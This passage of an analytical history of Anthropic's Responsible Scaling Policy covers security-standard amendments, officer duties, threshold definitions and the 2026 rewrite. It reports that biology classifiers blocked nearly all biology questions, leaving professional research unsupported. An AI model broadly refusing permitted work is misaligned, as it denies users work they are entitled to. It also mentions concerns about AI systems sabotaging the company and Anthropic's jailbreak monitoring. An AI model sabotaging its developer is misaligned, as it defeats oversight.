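The amendment of 14 May, just before the release, changed a footnote to the security standard. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes every insider who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights, whether or not a foreign state is involved. The standard still lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers, but the revised footnote limits this to employees without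 such access.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It argued that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For the separate threshold on automating AI research, it was more concerned about AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

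The first argument has some force, since a thief would still have to pass the model on to would-be attackers. But while Anthropic can repair a jailbreak, it cannot recall stolen weights. If theft matters so little at this level, it is also hard to see why CBRN-3 requires stronger security at all.

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (Greenblatt, 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). He pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many employees the exclusion covered, and guessed that it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised criminals without the old standard, because such groups commonly break in through an employee's account.

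Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy until the 14 May amendment. This could have happened if Anthropic had already found that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and its security met only the new wording. He also offered innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. He conceded that security might matter less for CBRN-3 than for the AI research thresholds, and that other companies had made worse commitments. Anthropic's changelog explains why the company thought these insiders unimportant, but not why it made the change that week. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a breach.

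Another problem is that Kaplan and Amodei, who ruled on whether the company met the easier standard, had presumably also proposed it, since the RSO and the chief executive propose changes to the policy.

The new wording caused a further dispute in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft held copies of the weights in their data centres. The standard still covers "corporate espionage teams", and he thought such a team at one of these companies could extract the weights if a senior executive ordered it.

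Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that the May amendment had put this scenario out of scope, which implied that "insiders" could include people at partner companies. Habryka called that a strained use of the word. Karnofsky later wrote that he had thought the excluded group was people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he did not know why the footnote's wording was broader. He still believed that Anthropic met the standard, but added that the decision was not his.

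Habryka thought such a theft fairly unlikely and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. The exchange showed that, six months after the amendment, a well-informed employee could not explain the wording of a rule the company said it was meeting. Kaplan, whose job included settling such questions, is not known to have ruled publicly on what "insider" means.

### The officer's duties after release

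The RSO's responsibility continued after approval. In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic committed to watching for signs that its argument for the safeguards' sufficiency was weakening, such as widely available jailbreaks, leaked access keys, or jailbreaks selling on the black market for more than the bounty pays. If a change could materially affect the argument, the RSO must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The RSO must also consider the same factors before Anthropic releases a significantly different model, uses an existing one in a new kind of product, or offers a form of access that makes the safeguards harder to enforce.

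The policy called for Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk range. Anthropic mostly listed subjects to monitor, without setting the levels at which the RSO would have to act, and it described the possible responses as examples, not commitments. Kaplan therefore had wide discretion over when the 30-day deadline started to run.

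The Opus 4 safeguards were due for yearly re-approval by 22 May 2026. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the version that required it. Anthropic's log of policy updates lists no re-approval between May 2025 and May 2026. A review may have taken place privately or in another form, since the company now publishes Risk Reports covering its safeguards and security controls every three to six months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, understood the new policy to keep the ASL-3 protections in place across Anthropic's models.

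The same log lists no lapse in the ASL-3 safeguards for that year. It does not show how often effective public jailbreaks were available, so outsiders cannot use it to check the 2025 forecast. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting breaches, which gives staff more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

In 2025 Anthropic wanted its biology classifiers to block a narrow range of harmful information and affect few users. It later released Claude Fable 5, a model it believed could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced retrained classifiers that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's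 tests, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic wrote that the alternative to such broad initial blocking was delaying the model's general release by weeks or months.

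## Outside reactions and later changes to the rules (May 2025 to December 2026)

Early coverage of the Opus 4 release treated it as a test of whether an AI company can police itself. In TIME, Perrigo called the release the policy's "first real test" and wrote that Anthropic had so far kept to its rules, which were among the few constraints on any AI company while Congress had not regulated the most advanced models. He also noted that the policy was voluntary, that Anthropic judged its own compliance, and that the only outside penalty for a breach was possible damage to its reputation.

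Anthropic argued that the policy gave it a commercial reason to be careful, because it would lose customers if a model had to wait for safeguards. That incentive was substantial, since Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year. But when safeguards are late, the same incentive gives the company a reason to judge them sufficient or to loosen the rules. The Opus 4 release did not show how Anthropic would respond to late safeguards, because the company had started work on them months earlier.

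In a later blog post, *who elected anthropic*, vizierprime accepted that the policy was "a genuine safety document" and that Kaplan took the work seriously, but objected that Anthropic decides whether its own models cross thresholds it wrote itself, much as drug companies once ran the trials their own drugs had to pass. The comparison is fair about the final decision. It leaves out the two government institutes that tested Opus 4 before release but had no vote in that decision.

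### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had abandoned one of its earliest commitments. He credited the company with following through on most of the others.

In September 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Version 1.0 of the policy specified that, before training ASL-3 models, the company would define both the capabilities that called for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", which were tests to show that a model was getting close to them. The apparent purpose was to set the next threshold before Anthropic had a nearly finished product that crossed it.

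Anthropic ended this commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025. The company explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into separate levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Less than two months later, Lovely wrote that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision and the published version history. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but replied that the promised warning-sign tests were still missing.

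Each side was partly right. Anthropic disclosed the change plainly in the changelog at the end of the policy, but the summary of version 2.1 in its online log mentions only the new commitment, not the one it replaced. The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 was also incomplete, because the changelog records the decision under March 2025.

Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4 depends on what the term means. In version 2.2, Anthropic matched thresholds to safeguards as follows:

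| Threshold | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| CBRN-3: significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4: substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | ASL-4 deployment and security expected, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4: full automation of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
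| AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Since October 2024, "ASL-4" had referred to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic had said little about them except that the security part would guard against theft by states, so Lovely was right in that sense. The 2023 promise, however, concerned capabilities and tests. Anthropic had defined the capabilities, but the policy contained no tests. The Opus 4 system card described tests for ruling out ASL-4, so some existed by the release. Anthropic had promised to settle the tests before training the model but has not shown that it did, and at least one had no clear pass mark.

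In an online discussion of the article, an Anthropic employee called the charge false and cited CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the two ASL-4 thresholds. The employee was wrong about AI R&D-4, which required only ASL-3 security and the written case. Other participants pointed out that, with ASL-3 in place, Anthropic could therefore build a model able to replace its junior researchers without having to add any protection against misuse.

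Lovely later described the change as minor compared with what other AI companies had done. He was more concerned that commitments a company can change are not worth much. The spokesperson had disputed that Anthropic could change them at any time, pointing to the policy's formal amendment procedure. That procedure prevents casual changes, but everyone involved in it except the Trust belongs to the company. Lovely added that the Trust appeared to be behind schedule. It was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

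Anthropic had a sound reason for the change, since the table shows that thresholds and safeguards did not correspond neatly, but it could have kept the promise for each threshold separately. The replacement also allowed more delay, because Anthropic had to describe a threshold's safeguards only before training or deploying a model that reached it.

### Later models under ASL-3

Anthropic kept using ASL-3 for its leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. By late 2025, the harder question was whether a new model needed more than ASL-3. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.5, released that November, crossed neither the CBRN-4 nor the AI R&D-4 threshold.

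A blog post on that decision, *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), objected that a model could significantly help a state programme with advanced weapons and still fall below CBRN-4, as long as it did not bring the programme up to the top level. This is a fair reading of the detailed definition in version 2.2, which describes people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists coming close to a world-class state team. The threshold's broader wording would also cover substantially faster work on existing weapons.

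On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had taken the same approach with Opus 4, applying the stricter measure without settling whether it had to.

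Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* that ASL-3 was the correct standard for the model. But he argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment is no longer unconditional in version 3.0.

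Anthropic gives its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a revision of the new text that took effect on 8 July. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will follow the more ambitious recommendations only under certain conditions. For instance, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

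A footnote to version 2.2 had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The rewrite made this exception the basis of the policy. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Its argument about competition is reasonable, but the change also confirms part of what critics told TIME in 2025, that such policies might fail when competition made them most necessary.

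Anthropic considered it a success that the earlier rules had forced difficult work across several teams, and it designed a new Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals to have the same effect. The months of preparation for ASL-3 are an obvious example of such work, though Anthropic does not mention the 2025 activation when it makes this point. The company also concluded that fixing a list of controls for future levels was "overly rigid". It now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has, so it never published the full ASL-4 standard that Lovely had asked about.

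The new policy leaves Anthropic free to be more cautious than its rules require. In April 2026, version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company could pause development or deployment even when none of the listed conditions applied. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the announcement in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's essay also proposes principles for legislation. The pause shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but because the pause is voluntary, the company can end it when it chooses.

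The RSP remains voluntary, but the criticism that nothing outside Anthropic constrains the company is weaker than it was in 2025. GovAI notes that policies like the RSP have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic addresses its duties under such laws in separate documents.

### What became of the joint decision

In 2025, the chief executive and the RSO ruled on a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report before Anthropic released Opus 4. Under version 3.4, they still make the "ultimate determination", but they now approve a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. They decide whether its assessment is adequate and settle any resulting deployment or development plans. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it need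 not produce a Risk Report for each release.

The two executives also judge a broader question than before, because a Risk Report must estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Version 3.4 omits the default rule that had effectively settled the choice of ASL-3 for Opus 4.

The executives have less power in one respect. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. In 2025, they only received the decision. For other Risk Reports, the chief executive and the RSO inform both bodies promptly after approval.

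The RSO's duties changed little, except that the company, rather than the officer, is now responsible for promptly telling the Board about serious breaches. Anthropic also dropped the footnote that let either executive settle an unintentional ambiguity. Staff can now report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and the Board receives quarterly updates on such reports.

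Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly unredacted text. But a review requested by the Trust can be private, and under the timetable reviewers receive the report only after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete reviews before the Board and the Trust consider a report.

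Apart from such requests by the Trust, outside review is required only if a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information. That threshold is higher than the old AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress.

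### Who holds the office

Anthropic does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer in version 3.4 of its policy. A blog post by vizierprime, written after the February rewrite, still gives Kaplan the title, but it is weak evidence. There is no known announcement of a successor, so Kaplan probably still held the post in December 2026.

If so, the officer also belongs to the group that controls the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which partly answers Lovely's complaint about its late appointments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thought it looked more like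 a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

### Biological weapons in late 2026

Anthropic now divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. CB-1 covers help with known weapons and largely replaces CBRN-3, while CB-2 covers help with new ones. These thresholds no longer include radiological or nuclear weapons. The new wording also resolves an inconsistency in the old policy. To reach CB-1, a model must help people both create or obtain a weapon and deploy it, so help with a single stage is no longer enough.

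The question Kaplan and Amodei left open for Opus 4 now matters much less in practice. Anthropic treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities and applies ASL-3 protections, which it has promised to maintain or improve. It did so for Claude Opus 5 and, in a September 2026 system card, for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, whereas in 2025 it had left the smaller Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

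The difficult judgment is now whether a model has reached CB-2. Under Anthropic's May 2026 revision, a model meets this threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to new weapons. The test is whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to design and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

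In *claude fable 5*, a system card that also covers the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic would have found it hard to argue, given that belief, that the model was sufficiently far below CBRN-4, and if it could not, it would have had to treat the model as needing ASL-4. The new threshold requires more than significant help, and the new policy does not require a margin below it.

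Crossing CB-2 would also change less than crossing CBRN-4 would have. Anthropic plans to respond with protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt much stronger security, enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model's weights, but does not commit to doing so on its own.

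Anthropic has some newer evidence on how well ASL-3-type protections work, which matters because it plans to rely on them at both levels. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Monitoring caught some suspicious users, but the announcement gives no indication of how many it missed. In October, the company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants together. Anthropic judged the result itself, comparing the two on its biological weapons classifiers using bounties that ran from April to September.
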